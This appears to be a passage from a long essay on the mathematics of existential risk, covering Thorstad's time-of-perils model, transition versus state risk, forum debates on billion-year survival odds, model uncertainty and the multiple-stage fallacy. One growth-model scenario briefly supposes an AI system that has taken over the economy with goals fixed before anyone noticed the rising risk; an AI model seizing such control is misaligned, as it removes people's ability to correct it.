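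The period risk in this example falls from 33% in the first generation to 22% in the second and 16% in the third, because a surviving line has usually grown. Starting with more settlements greatly improves the chance of survival. With 25 independent lines, the chance that at least one lasts for ever is over 99%.

All of this assumes that settlements fail independently. Eubanks gives the example of a giant comet that wipes out a whole population at once. If such a disaster has even a 0.1% chance of happening in each generation, the chance of surviving 10,000 generations is below 0.005%, however many settlements there are. Eubanks concludes that, for survival without end, any remaining shared risks must keep declining. By the finite-sum criterion, they must also decline fast enough for their sum to be finite.

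Adding settlements makes survival more likely if extinction requires all of them to fail. But if any one settlement can destroy the rest, each new one adds to the risk. With a million settlements, each with a one-in-a-million chance per century of releasing something that kills everyone, the risk of extinction is 63% per century.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a similar distinction to question the hope that settling space would make humanity safe. Settlement would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and total risk at one in six, so removing the natural part would barely change the total. Ord attributes much of the rest to engineered pandemics and to AI systems with harmful goals, either of which might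 reach other planets. Some of Thorstad's readers replied that distance would at least contain an accidental laboratory leak, and would give people more time to detect a pathogen designed to spread unnoticed. These are reasons to expect some reduction in risk, but they do not show how large it would be.

### Growth that raises or lowers the risk

To survive indefinitely, anything that cannot make independent copies of itself has to keep getting better at foreseeing and avoiding danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model, which Thorstad examines in *High risk, low reward*, gives conditions under which a society would do so. In the model, producing consumer goods raises the risk of extinction, and producing safety lowers it. As people become richer, further consumption adds less to their welfare, while they have more to lose. A society that allocates its resources optimally therefore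 shifts labour and research towards safety. Under the model's conditions, the risk may rise for a few centuries but then falls exponentially, so the risks add up to a finite sum and humanity has a real chance of lasting billions of years.

Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for expecting risk to fall, but doubts two of its assumptions. Most people who consider the risk high blame new technology more than consumption, and safety research also produces new technology. A system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth, for instance, can also deflect them towards it. Societies also don't allocate resources optimally, because each country would suffer only part of the harm from a global catastrophe and would prefer that others paid to prevent it.

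Growiec and Prettner calculate the chance of survival if nobody spends anything on reducing the risk. In one of their scenarios, an AI system has taken over the economy, and its goals became fixed before anyone realised that growth was raising the risk. They assume the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth adds the same amount to the hazard every year. If consumption starts at its minimum level, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−εgt²/2), where g is the growth rate and ε is the strength of the link between consumption and risk. The expected lifespan is √(π/(2εg)). With growth of 30% a year and an illustrative ε of 0.001, that is 72 years, and it would double if growth were a quarter as fast.

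Extinction is certain in this model because the hazard stays above a fixed positive level, so its sum over time is infinite. Extinction is also certain in another version, where the hazard rises to a ceiling and stays there. A hazard that keeps rising only brings extinction sooner. Neither growth model uses historical data to estimate how much safety a given amount of spending buys, so the models identify which conditions matter but can't establish whether the world meets them.

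### The time of perils

Thorstad replied to Bostrom that a cut in cumulative risk over a billion years may look tiny but requires an enormous fall in the risk per period. He adds that people alive today may be able to lower the risk in this century and perhaps a few nearby ones, but can hardly expect to control it a million centuries from now. How much they achieve by surviving this century therefore depends on the risks that remain afterwards.

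Thorstad illustrates this with an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. With a biological risk of 2% a century, the top of one range they used, each year of life saved costs 12.5 cents. Thorstad keeps their other figures but supposes that the total risk from all causes is 20% a century. Humanity can then expect only four more centuries, and the cost per year of life rises to $50. If the spending lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises to $250.

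People who think the present risk is high can still expect a long future if they accept what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations acquiring the power to destroy themselves before they learned to control it, with some perishing and the rest reaching safety. In Thorstad's model, the risk stays at r per century for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, so the chance of surviving those N centuries is (1 − r)^N.

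The table sets r at 20%. Its last three columns give the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries of human life as valuable as the present one:

| Length of the perils | Chance of getting through | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
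| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk now has large value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of dying for one weekend with another who faces it for a year. The first should do a great deal to reduce the danger, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do.

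Even the later risk in the last column, 0.01% a century, is far too high to make survival over a billion years likely. It gives an expected future of about a million years. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to fall from 20% to 7 in 100 million a century, a factor of nearly three million.

Thorstad argues that the usual reasons for optimism don't support nearly as large a fall in risk as is required. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, which might mean that countries learn to act together. If a country with 5% of the world's people united with all the others, its government would care about twenty times as many people. For China or India, which each have more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven. On Thorstad's reasoning, unity would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to countries of these sizes. A twentyfold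 increase in concern could reduce the risk by more or less than twentyfold, but nobody has explained how greater wisdom would reduce it a millionfold.

### How likely is a very safe future?

Ord accepts the arithmetic, but replies to Thorstad that Bostrom needs only a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that risk will fall to about one in a billion a year. The precaution Bostrom wants to fund only has to help humanity survive until risk falls, not cause the fall itself. Ord adds that such low risks occur in nature, since the nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid, has lasted about 500 million years. Even a 1-in-400 chance of matching it would add more than a million years to humanity's expected future.

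The nautilus is weaker evidence than it looks. It is a family of species, not a single species, and biologists remember it because it outlasted so many others. It has also faced mostly natural dangers, whereas the high estimates of risk for humanity come from dangers people create. But Ord's main point does not depend on the nautilus. A small credence in a very safe future contributes more to the expected length of the future than a large credence in a dangerous one.

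The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes the same case with numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could in principle reach a state with almost no risk, and a 10% chance that, after averting one catastrophe, it would get there before another struck. Together these reduce the value of averting the first catastrophe by a factor of 100, which is small compared with the size of the possible future. They also imply about a 1% chance of very long survival, far above what the fixed-risk formula would give. But both 10% figures are illustrative, and the conclusion about survival is no more reliable than they are.

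Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, has given reasons for a much higher figure. In a forum discussion of Thorstad's work, he argued that the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Wealth and technology would protect people against natural disasters, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would protect them against disease. Countries outside a nuclear war could survive the cold and darkness that followed. Local manufacturing would make economies easier to rebuild, and settlements in space would guard against local disasters. AI systems with good aims could block those with bad aims and enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

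Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching such a state. He points out that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that it won't. If the chance is one half, the expected future is half as long as it would be if safety were certain, which makes almost no difference on a scale of powers of ten.

Most items on Shulman's list describe how particular risks could become low. For survival over a billion years, they must all stay low, and Thorstad has objected in discussion that this is the hard part. Even rare returns of high risk would greatly reduce the chance of survival. Suppose the later risk is zero except in one century in every million, when it returns to 20%. That would happen ten times in a billion years and cut the chance of survival to 11%. If it happened once every 100,000 centuries, the chance would be about 2 in 10 billion.

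Shulman's last reason bears most directly on this, because a permanent system for enforcing treaties could prevent the flares. Thorstad leaves out this kind of argument. In both of his papers on the time of perils, he sets aside the possibility that AI will end it, because he considers the question too large for a single paper. His case against a lasting fall in risk therefore applies only to the other reasons for expecting one. He also maintains that such a large and permanent fall needs a positive argument, which raises the question of who bears the burden of proof.

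### One dangerous passage at an unknown date

In the time of perils model, humanity faces a 20% risk in each century that the dangerous period lasts. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who has worked on existential risk, thinks this is the wrong way to describe much of the danger. He distinguishes state risk, which continues for as long as a situation lasts, from transition risk, which people face once, when they move from one situation to another. For a sailor, the chance of falling overboard at any moment is a state risk, while the chance of falling while putting up the sail is a transition risk.

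Suppose that putting up the sail carries a 50% risk of falling in and that there is otherwise no risk at all. Nobody knows when the attempt will come. Cotton-Barratt applies Laplace's rule, counting from one century ago. Since no attempt came in that century, there is a one-in-three chance of one in the next, and so a one-in-six chance, or about 16%, of falling in. If no attempt comes then either, the chance for the following century is one in four, then one in five, and so on:

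| Century from now | Chance that the attempt comes then | Period risk | Chance of still being aboard at its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 33% | 16.7% | 83% |
| 2nd | 17% | 10% | 75% |
| 3rd | 10% | 6.7% | 70% |
| 10th | 1.5% | 1.3% | 58% |
| 100th | 0.02% | 0.02% | 51% |

The risk in the kth century is 2/((k + 2)(k + 3)). It shrinks roughly as 1/k², so the risks for all centuries have a finite sum, two thirds. The chance of never falling in is 50%, because the attempt is certain to come eventually and carries a 50% risk whenever it does. But someone who knew only the first century's risk, one sixth, and applied it to every century would get a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries and about a 1-in-80-million chance of lasting a hundred.

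The example also weakens Thorstad's requirement that the period of peril be short. On these assumptions, the average wait for the attempt is infinite, and the danger is not certain to have passed by any particular century. But waiting adds no risk, because the boat is safe until someone touches the sail. For a danger like this, Cotton-Barratt suggests debating the risk of the transition instead of the risk per century.

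A critic who writes as titotal objected that the metaphor hides the real disagreement, which is over why this transition, out of the many that society is always going through, should be the one that ends in safety. The invention of nuclear weapons was also a transition, but it created a lasting risk that rises and falls with politics. In titotal's view, technology has added such risks throughout history, and future inventions could add more.

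Cotton-Barratt agreed that nuclear risk is mainly a state risk, and said that he mostly had AI in mind. The sail example shows how someone who believes that risk will fall should do the calculation, but he agreed that it gives no reason to believe this. The two kinds of risk can also overlap. While the sail is going up, a freak wave could wash the sailor overboard at any moment. The wave is a state risk while the job lasts, but it is also part of the transition risk of the whole job.

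Then titotal asked why the risk to humanity should fall almost to zero, when it might settle at something like 1% a century. Adding that state risk to the sail example raises the total risk in the first century only slightly, from 16.7% to 17.5%. But it reduces the chance of lasting 100 centuries from 51% to 19%, and the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries from 50% to 0.002%.

Cotton-Barratt accepts that a lasting risk of 1% would rule out a very long future. But if some achievable way of organising society would make the risk extremely low, he expects people to put serious effort into finding it. He argues that to give a very long future a negligible chance, a person would have to be confident either that no such arrangement exists or that humanity has almost no hope of reaching it. He considers the first unlikely, partly because engineers already know how to build systems that detect and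 correct their own errors. He finds the second more plausible, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it.

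## Judging the whole span directly, and which number should give way

In his last argument, Cotton-Barratt considers the whole future at once, without multiplying period estimates, and asks how confident anyone could be that it will be short. If a credence reached this way conflicts with a product of period estimates, coherence alone doesn't determine which number to revise. The fullest debate on that choice is in the forum thread AGB opened on 28 December 2020, where Christiano, Cotton-Barratt and others replied over the next seven months.

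AGB asked for the best arguments that extinction risk will eventually fall to extremely low levels. The usual argument was that the future is very uncertain, so everyone should give humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. AGB suspected that the 1% figure came from the habit of speaking in percentages. If everyone used basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), as people in finance do, the standard figure for "very unlikely" might be one basis point. If everyone used micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death), it might be one in a million. The choice matters because a 1% chance of lasting a billion years adds 10 million years to humanity's expected future, while a chance of one basis point adds 100,000 and a chance of one in a million adds only 1,000.

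AGB also pointed out that people can reasonably be very confident that a large conjunction is false. The chance of 30 heads in a row from a fair coin is about one in a billion, and survival for a billion years is a far longer conjunction. Giving civilisation a 50% chance of surviving each doubling of its age results in a 0.001% chance of lasting that long, and AGB considered even that generous. This rule starts from a risk of about 0.007% a year, and most estimates based on known dangers are higher. It also implies that risk falls with age, while the known dangers seem to be growing.

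Christiano denied that he was anchoring on percentages. He told AGB that the burden of proof grows as a probability approaches 1, and that "100 is getting to be a big number". AGB replied that someone who grew up using millionths would say the same about a million. Commenters on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* discuss a gap of six orders of magnitude between answers in percentages and answers in odds, which is some evidence that units matter. But AGB's objection only removes a reason for stopping at 1%, without giving one for choosing 0.01% instead.

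It may not be a mistake to give similar estimates for a million years and for a billion, though AGB called people's estimates "eerily similar" and took this as a further sign of anchoring. The log-uniform prior that gives humanity a 43% chance of lasting a billion years gives it about a 70% chance of lasting a million, because most of the risk levels low enough for humanity to survive the shorter span are also low enough for it to survive the longer one.

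### What a conjunction proves

Christiano's first reply was that people can write almost any claim as a long conjunction. "Humanity goes extinct next year" means that Alice dies, and Bob dies, and so on through about eight billion names. If each person had an independent 1% chance of dying next year, the probability that they would all die is a decimal point followed by about 16 billion zeros. That isn't a reasonable estimate of extinction risk, because one catastrophe could kill everyone. Similarly, one very stable form of society could keep humanity alive for millions of centuries. Christiano concluded that people have to estimate the probability of such common causes directly, and that the length of a conjunction doesn't show that it is improbable without an argument that its parts are independent.

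This defeats the comparison with a fair coin, but it does less damage to the 0.001%. The doubling rule doesn't treat centuries as independent. It puts the risk at 1% for the next century and at about 1 in 5 million for a century that begins when civilisation is 500 million years old. The reply does leave open whether 50% is the right chance for each doubling of civilisation's age. A billion more years takes 16.6 doublings, and modest changes to that figure have large effects:

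| Chance of surviving each doubling | Chance of lasting another billion years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001% |
| 76% | 1% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 96% | 51% |

Christiano's estimate is about 96% per doubling and AGB's is 50%, and neither sounds unreasonable. Few people would claim to know whether the right figure is 76% or 90% for a doubling that begins 300 million years from now.

The chance need not be the same for every doubling either. AGB recalled once giving humanity less than a 50% chance of reaching the year 2150 and less than a 10% chance of reaching 3000, and remained far more cynical than Christiano about whether people would keep trying to reduce risk for that long, citing mainly the weak response to climate change. But a 10% chance of reaching 3000 only limits the chance of lasting a billion years to 10%. To lower it to 0.001%, a person must also believe that if humanity reaches 3000, it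 has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of surviving the rest of the billion years, and pessimism about the present can't justify that belief by itself.

Christiano said his most important argument was an analogy with computers. Suppose someone in the early 20th century had asked whether a machine could ever perform trillions of operations without an error that spoiled the result. All the machines they knew made errors fairly often, and larger machines had more parts that could fail, including the parts meant to correct errors. If each operation has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a trillion correct operations in a row are practically impossible. But if five machines perform every operation and the majority decides, at least three must fail together to cause an error. If they fail independently and the voting is reliable, the expected number of errors in a trillion operations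 is about 0.00001.

Engineers made computers reliable by watching them fail and improving them, but humanity can't lose a few civilisations to learn how to build a better one. People who design weapons also adapt to the precautions against them, unlike random faults. Christiano accepted that critics could accuse him of picking computers with hindsight, but asked what class of things they were an exception to. States and companies are one possible class, since none from 5,000 years ago still exists. His example is still a good reason not to infer near-certain failure from a large number of risky steps, but the history of computers is weak evidence about how likely people are to find an equally reliable design for a civilisation.

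### Who has to justify an extreme number

Christiano thinks people should give fairly high probabilities to the claims that a very stable civilisation is possible and that people will try to build one. He can imagine someone arguing him down from one half to a quarter or even an eighth, but thinks each further halving would be much harder. Getting from one half to 0.001% takes almost 16 halvings.

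A sceptic might answer that "no danger will prove impossible to reduce" is a conjunction, because it covers every possible danger. Christiano replies that "this danger is impossible to reduce" is a conjunction too, because it covers every possible way of reducing it. He regards this as a stalemate, which he thinks is enough to justify uncertainty.

Thorstad instead puts the burden of proof on those who expect a large and permanent fall in risk. Someone who gives such a fall a 2% chance could accept both Thorstad's reason not to expect it and Christiano's reason not to be almost certain that it won't happen. But a 2% chance of a billion years is worth 20 million years in expectation, so this person's view of the value of preventing extinction would be much closer to Christiano's.

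A general rule against extreme credences can't work, because it would have to apply to too many claims. If we had to give humanity at least a 1% chance of ending in each of the next thousand periods of a million years, the chances would add up to at least 1,000%. AGB raised the related problem that anyone who forbids extreme credences about a class of events must ensure that no event in the class amounts to a great many others in it all happening. So the class can't include both surviving for a billion years and surviving each millennium given survival up to its start.

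Christiano answers that very small probabilities are common for complex statements but seldom justified for simple ones. It is hard to say which kind a survival claim is, and the estimate can depend heavily on the answer. Beckstead, for example, reached his 1-in-10,000 chance of lasting 100 trillion years by applying a 1% minimum twice. Applying it once, to the whole span, would have given 1%, a hundred times higher. The rule therefore can't be used to choose between a direct estimate and a product, because its result depends on which one a person starts with.

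### Doubt about the model

Max Daniel replied to AGB in early January 2021 with an argument from model uncertainty, or doubt about which model of the risk is right. He imagined taking a coin from his pocket and asking how likely its first 30 flips were to all be heads. For a fair coin, the answer is about one in a billion. But if one coin in a thousand always lands heads, the answer is about one in a thousand, a million times higher. To stay near one in a billion, a person would have to be more than 99.9999999% sure that the coin was not strongly biased. Daniel thought a person might be able to defend 99.99% confidence, but not 99.9999999%.

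Daniel credits the general point to *Probing the Improbable*, by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), which concerns scientific reports that give a tiny probability of catastrophe. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report estimates P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader needs P(X), which also depends on what happens if it is not:

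P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report's estimate of the probability of the catastrophe is one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the reader's probability should be just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility of a flaw.

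Ord and colleagues give evidence that one in a thousand is not too pessimistic. They cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, make dosing errors in about 1 to 2% of cases. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven needed around 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The analysis was in fact flawed, because it relied on Earth's having survived similar natural collisions and did not account for the fact that any observers must live on a planet that has survived. Two other researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected calculation still gave a very low risk.

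The legal analysis *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The fixed-risk model produces even smaller numbers for human survival, such as 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for a million years at a risk of 1% a century. Nobody should think survival that unlikely, because the chance that the risk will not stay at 1% is far greater. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about a model lowers extremely high estimates just as it raises extremely low ones, so someone whose model makes extinction within a billion years practically certain should be less sure of it than the model implies.

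It is harder to determine how much less sure to be. Suppose someone accepts the doubling rule's 0.001% but thinks there is a 10% chance that the rule is badly wrong. If they give humanity a 10% chance of lasting a billion years in that case, their overall credence is about 1%. If they give it 0.1%, their overall credence is about 0.01%. The result depends mostly on the chance of survival if the model is wrong, and Ord and colleagues call the corresponding term in their own example the most difficult to estimate. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* finds it striking that Thorstad and other academic critics don't adequately consider model uncertainty. That is a fair complaint against anyone who treats a single model's output as their credence, but it doesn't establish what their credence should be instead.

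Daniel suggests asking how fundamentally the best model would have to be wrong for an outcome to occur. For a collider to destroy the world, or for someone to find the philosopher's stone, physicists would have to be wrong about basic physics. A very long future seems consistent with known physics and with plausible theories of economics, technology and cultural change, so it deserves a higher credence. Cotton-Barratt added that natural disasters no civilisation could prevent, such as a collapse of the vacuum, appear extremely rare. He found the dangers people create harder to bound. He could imagine political systems stable enough to contain them, but warned that such systems might be horrific to live in.

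This test also explains why model uncertainty doesn't rule out every tiny probability. Ord and colleagues repeat a remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. A ticket holder may be wrong about how the draw works, but has no reason to think the mistake favours their own ticket. With human survival, a pessimistic model could be wrong in recognisable ways that would make a long future likely. For example, people might gain lasting control over dangerous technology.

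A pessimist can reduce the doubt by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, there is only a 1% chance that both are. AGB offers two arguments, the doubling rule and the high level of known risks. But both assume that the distant future will resemble the past or present, so both could fail if civilisation became much safer.

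When doubt about a model affects every year, a forecaster should also count it only once, for the whole span. Suppose a future civilisation has an argument that its risk is one in a billion a year. With the same doubts as in the report's example, the risk for the first year is about one in a million. Someone who applied that risk independently to each of a billion years would get a survival chance of about 10⁻⁴³⁵. But if the argument is sound for one year, it is sound for all of them, as long as nothing relevant changes. There is then a 99.9% chance that the risk is one in a billion every year, which gives about a 37% chance of lasting a billion years. Only new doubts, for example about an invention that could make the argument obsolete, belong in the later periods.

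Daniel observed that averaging over models can produce credences that look inconsistent under any single model. For example, the earlier mixture of a 10% risk and a 1-in-100-million risk gave both a 9% risk for the coming century and a 9% chance of surviving ten million centuries. No single fixed-risk model could produce both figures, but they are coherent. Someone whose direct estimate of long-run survival seems far too high given their estimate of this century's risk should therefore check what they believe about later centuries before changing either number.

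### How often confident people are wrong

In August 2021, a commenter writing as Linch defended the range from 1% to 99% using forecasters' records. Linch guessed that when fairly good forecasters think about a new, well-defined question and become utterly confident, they are wrong between 0.1% and 5% of the time. Linch's own error rate was slightly under 1%, including errors from overlooking a "not" in the question or misunderstanding the data source.

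Linch also cited *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasts. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book related to it, the study collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they called sure things did not. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, published by Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock says that events the experts were 90% confident of happened about 70% of the time.

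Part of the 15% may come from rounding. The experts used an eleven-point scale with steps of ten percentage points, so someone whose estimate was 3% had to answer zero or 10%. But rounding to the nearest step could account for a failure rate of at most 5%.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. They also tested direct judgements of longer spans. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked forecasters for the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked for the probability that various borders would change. Specialists on nuclear proliferation were fairly well calibrated: their stated probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by four or five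 percentage points. They did better than non-specialists and better than a formula that always predicted the true average rate. Specialists on borders had no such advantage over non-specialists. The samples were small, with 47 forecasters on proliferation and only three countries that changed status.

These results suggest that people can sometimes judge a span of 25 years directly to within a few percentage points. They don't help us choose between 0.001% and 1% for a billion years, because forecasters were told to round both down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of all their answers. Direct judgements of extinction can also differ widely. AGB cites a Yale survey in which 39% of people put the odds that global warming will end the human race at 50% or more, while Linch gives climate change less than a 0.1% chance of directly causing extinction this century.

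More recent evidence doesn't support a general discount for overconfidence. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) studied 202 forecasters on the website Metaculus. When forecasters gave a 25% chance to an event with a fixed date, such as an election result, it happened 23.2% of the time, and their calibration was almost perfect overall. When they gave a 25% chance to an event that could happen on any day before a deadline, such as the dissolution of a parliament, it happened only 17.1% of the time.

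Hoga and Lehmann attribute this error to impatience. If they are right, it doesn't suggest that forecasts of extinction are too high, even though extinction can also happen on any day. Metaculus awards points soon after an event happens, but if it doesn't happen, forecasters have to wait until the deadline, so those who want points early have a reason to exaggerate its probability. They have no such reason with extinction, since nobody would be left to collect the points. But impatience may not be the whole explanation. Under the theory, a forecaster who believed 17% would report 25% only if they valued points for an early event about 60% more than points at the deadline. If forecasters also believe sudden events are more likely than they are, that error could carry over to extinction. The calibration curves cover only forecasts between 1% and 99%, so they don't show how often more confident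 forecasts are wrong.

Linch called the argument from forecasters' records weak and didn't apply it to every question, as the figure for climate change shows. A failure rate is an average over many questions, some much easier than others. It can make someone less confident that humanity will end within a billion years, but misreading a question or trusting a bad model doesn't mean the opposite answer is likely. As with model uncertainty, forecasters still need to estimate the chance of survival if their reasoning is wrong.

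### Civilisation, species or life

Direct estimates often start from a reference class, a group of similar things whose record is supposed to indicate how long this one will last. AGB used civilisation. Christiano asked why the estimate should not start from intelligent life, and pointed out that life has already survived the last billion years. Applying the same rule to each starting point gives very different answers:

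| What has lasted so far | Approximate age | Chance of another billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation | 10,000 years | 0.001% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 0.02% |
| Life on Earth | 4 billion years | 80% |

Christiano said that mixing several classes might be reasonable, but that only an extreme mixture would give an extreme answer. If a person gives life on Earth a weight of just 1% and divides the rest between civilisation and the species, the chance comes to about 0.8%. The doomsday argument infers a short future from the assumption that we are typical of all the people who will ever live. Christiano said that, similarly, this argument can justify great confidence only for someone who is equally confident of that assumption.

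The 80% is the chance that at least some life survives, even if only bacteria. Someone who cares about all intelligent successors to humanity still would not count bacteria, so life's long record is relevant only if it is also evidence about civilisation.

Cotton-Barratt tried to make that connection. He described life as a self-maintaining system that processes information, and noted that it has persisted for several billion years. Multicellular life and sexual selection have also persisted. Species die out, but the larger systems they belong to have continued. He suggested that civilisation is the next step in this series, a faster form of evolution based on information. On this view, something recognisable as civilisation might continue indefinitely, though perhaps without particular institutions or anything recognisably human.

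Daniel found this version more relevant than an appeal to life in general, but worried about survivorship bias, the error of counting only the cases that lasted. He imagined that organisms two billion years ago had begun "sphexual selection", an invented form of reproduction, which died out after 1,000 years. Biologists might never find any trace of it. Many such failures would suggest that new kinds of system usually die out quickly. With three successes and no failures, Laplace's rule gives the next kind of system an 80% chance of persisting. With 30 hidden failures as well, it gives 11%. Daniel guessed that biologists know enough about evolution to rule out an extremely high number of failures, but he wasn't sure.

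In May 2021, another commenter, Jonas Vollmer, offered two replies. The first was that sexual selection is a fairly simple solution to the problem that long-lived organisms evolve slowly, so there may not have been much room for alternatives. The second was that if there were many failed transitions, there must also have been many attempts, which makes it more likely that an information-based civilisation will eventually emerge. The second reply helps someone who would be content with any civilisation, including one that arose long after humanity had gone. But it doesn't raise the chance that the present one will last, and Vollmer asked whether its successors would share enough of our values.

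The choice of class also affects how long a billion years seems. Important changes in human society now happen within decades, so a billion years leaves time for an enormous number of them. Christiano answered that the present is a period of unusually fast growth that must soon end, and that change will probably slow when it does. If he is right, present levels of danger are a poor guide to most of the next billion years. But slower growth wouldn't remove weapons people had already invented, so the risk could stay high.

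### Where the extreme confidence goes

Daniel accepted AGB's point that anyone estimating survival over a billion years must hold an extreme credence about either the whole span or some of the millennia in it. AGB conceded that extreme credences could be justified for the later millennia. If humanity has already survived 500,000 millennia, it "really should have excellent odds" of surviving the next, because having lasted that long would be overwhelming evidence for a model that makes long survival possible. AGB compared this with most people's confidence that they won't die in the next second.

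The doubling rule already implies near certainty about late millennia, since it gives a 500-million-year-old civilisation a 99.9998% chance of surviving another thousand years. Christiano's estimate of one half and AGB's of 0.001% both imply near certainty there too, so the need for such confidence is no argument for a low estimate of the whole span. Accepting this near certainty doesn't raise the 0.001% either, because it applies only if humanity survives that long.

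People still disagree about how likely humanity is to reach a condition in which it could last that long. Someone who keeps an estimate of 0.001% can give humanity at most about a 1-in-50,000 chance of reaching a state from which it is as likely as not to survive a billion years. Daniel thought there was no very strong evidence for a long future, but he was about 90% confident that his credence in a billion years of civilisation would not fall below 0.1% in the next ten years. Christiano's estimate of one half requires a much stronger belief, that people will probably both find a stable way to organise society and keep to it. AGB still doubted that people would try consistently enough, though this was a gut response and not a reasoned claim. AGB thought the comparison with intelligent life was the part of the discussion most likely to prompt a change of mind.

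## Does multiplying many stages make probabilities too low?

AGB's 0.001% is the product of about 17 probabilities, none of them extreme. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made the remark about lotteries, distrusts small numbers reached this way. In a March 2016 Facebook post, he described what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists the stages an event has to pass through, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and gets a tiny answer. Since people can divide almost any event into stages, they can make almost any event look improbable, including events that later happen.

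Yudkowsky blames three habits for estimates that are too low. First, people often multiply the wrong probabilities, forgetting that each later stage needs a probability conditional on all the earlier ones having happened. Even those who remember this struggle to update enough on a surprise they have only imagined. Second, people treat optional stages as required and overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid probabilities near 1, so each added stage lowers the product. He adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

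He thinks reluctance to give high probabilities is especially dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence. They know that events people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time, as with Tetlock's experts, so they move each estimate towards the middle. Multiplying many of these cautious estimates produces a very confident prediction that the event won't happen.

### Silver's six stages for Trump

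In August 2015 Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages in Silver's article: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

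By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Two more at 50% each would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, implied a chance of about 74%. Yudkowsky suggested this meant something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning at the convention. He pointed out how overconfident those figures would have sounded without a market to support them.

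Yudkowsky mainly blames the low forecast on poor conditioning. In August, Silver probably pictured the weak candidate he expected Trump to be and asked how that candidate would do in the spring. A Trump who had already won through four stages would be stronger. Arbital adds that the last stage proved optional, because Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. Leaving that stage out would have doubled the original forecast to about 3%.

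Poor conditioning on the last two stages explains only part of the error. If Silver had given them the markets' combined probability of 74% instead of 25%, his August forecast would have been 4.6%. After Trump won, Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate" (quoted in a MetaFilter post, *We didn't just get unlucky*, 2016). A forecast of 10% from six equal stages would have required about 68% for each.

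Silver instead thought the main problem might have been that his early forecasts didn't use a statistical model, according to Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016). Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* blames analysts' commitment to "The Party Decides", a theory that party insiders largely determine who wins the nomination. A forecaster who believed that theory would have given Trump a low chance without listing any stages.

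One nomination is weak evidence about a method. Trump's victory was about three times as likely if the markets' 74% was right as if the 25% was. Two heads in a row are stronger evidence that a coin is two-headed rather than fair, because they favour it by four to one. Traders also knew more than that Trump had passed four stages, including his margins and his remaining rivals. An estimate made in August has to average over narrow escapes and easy wins in those stages, so 25% could have been a reasonable average even if 74% was right given how he actually passed them.

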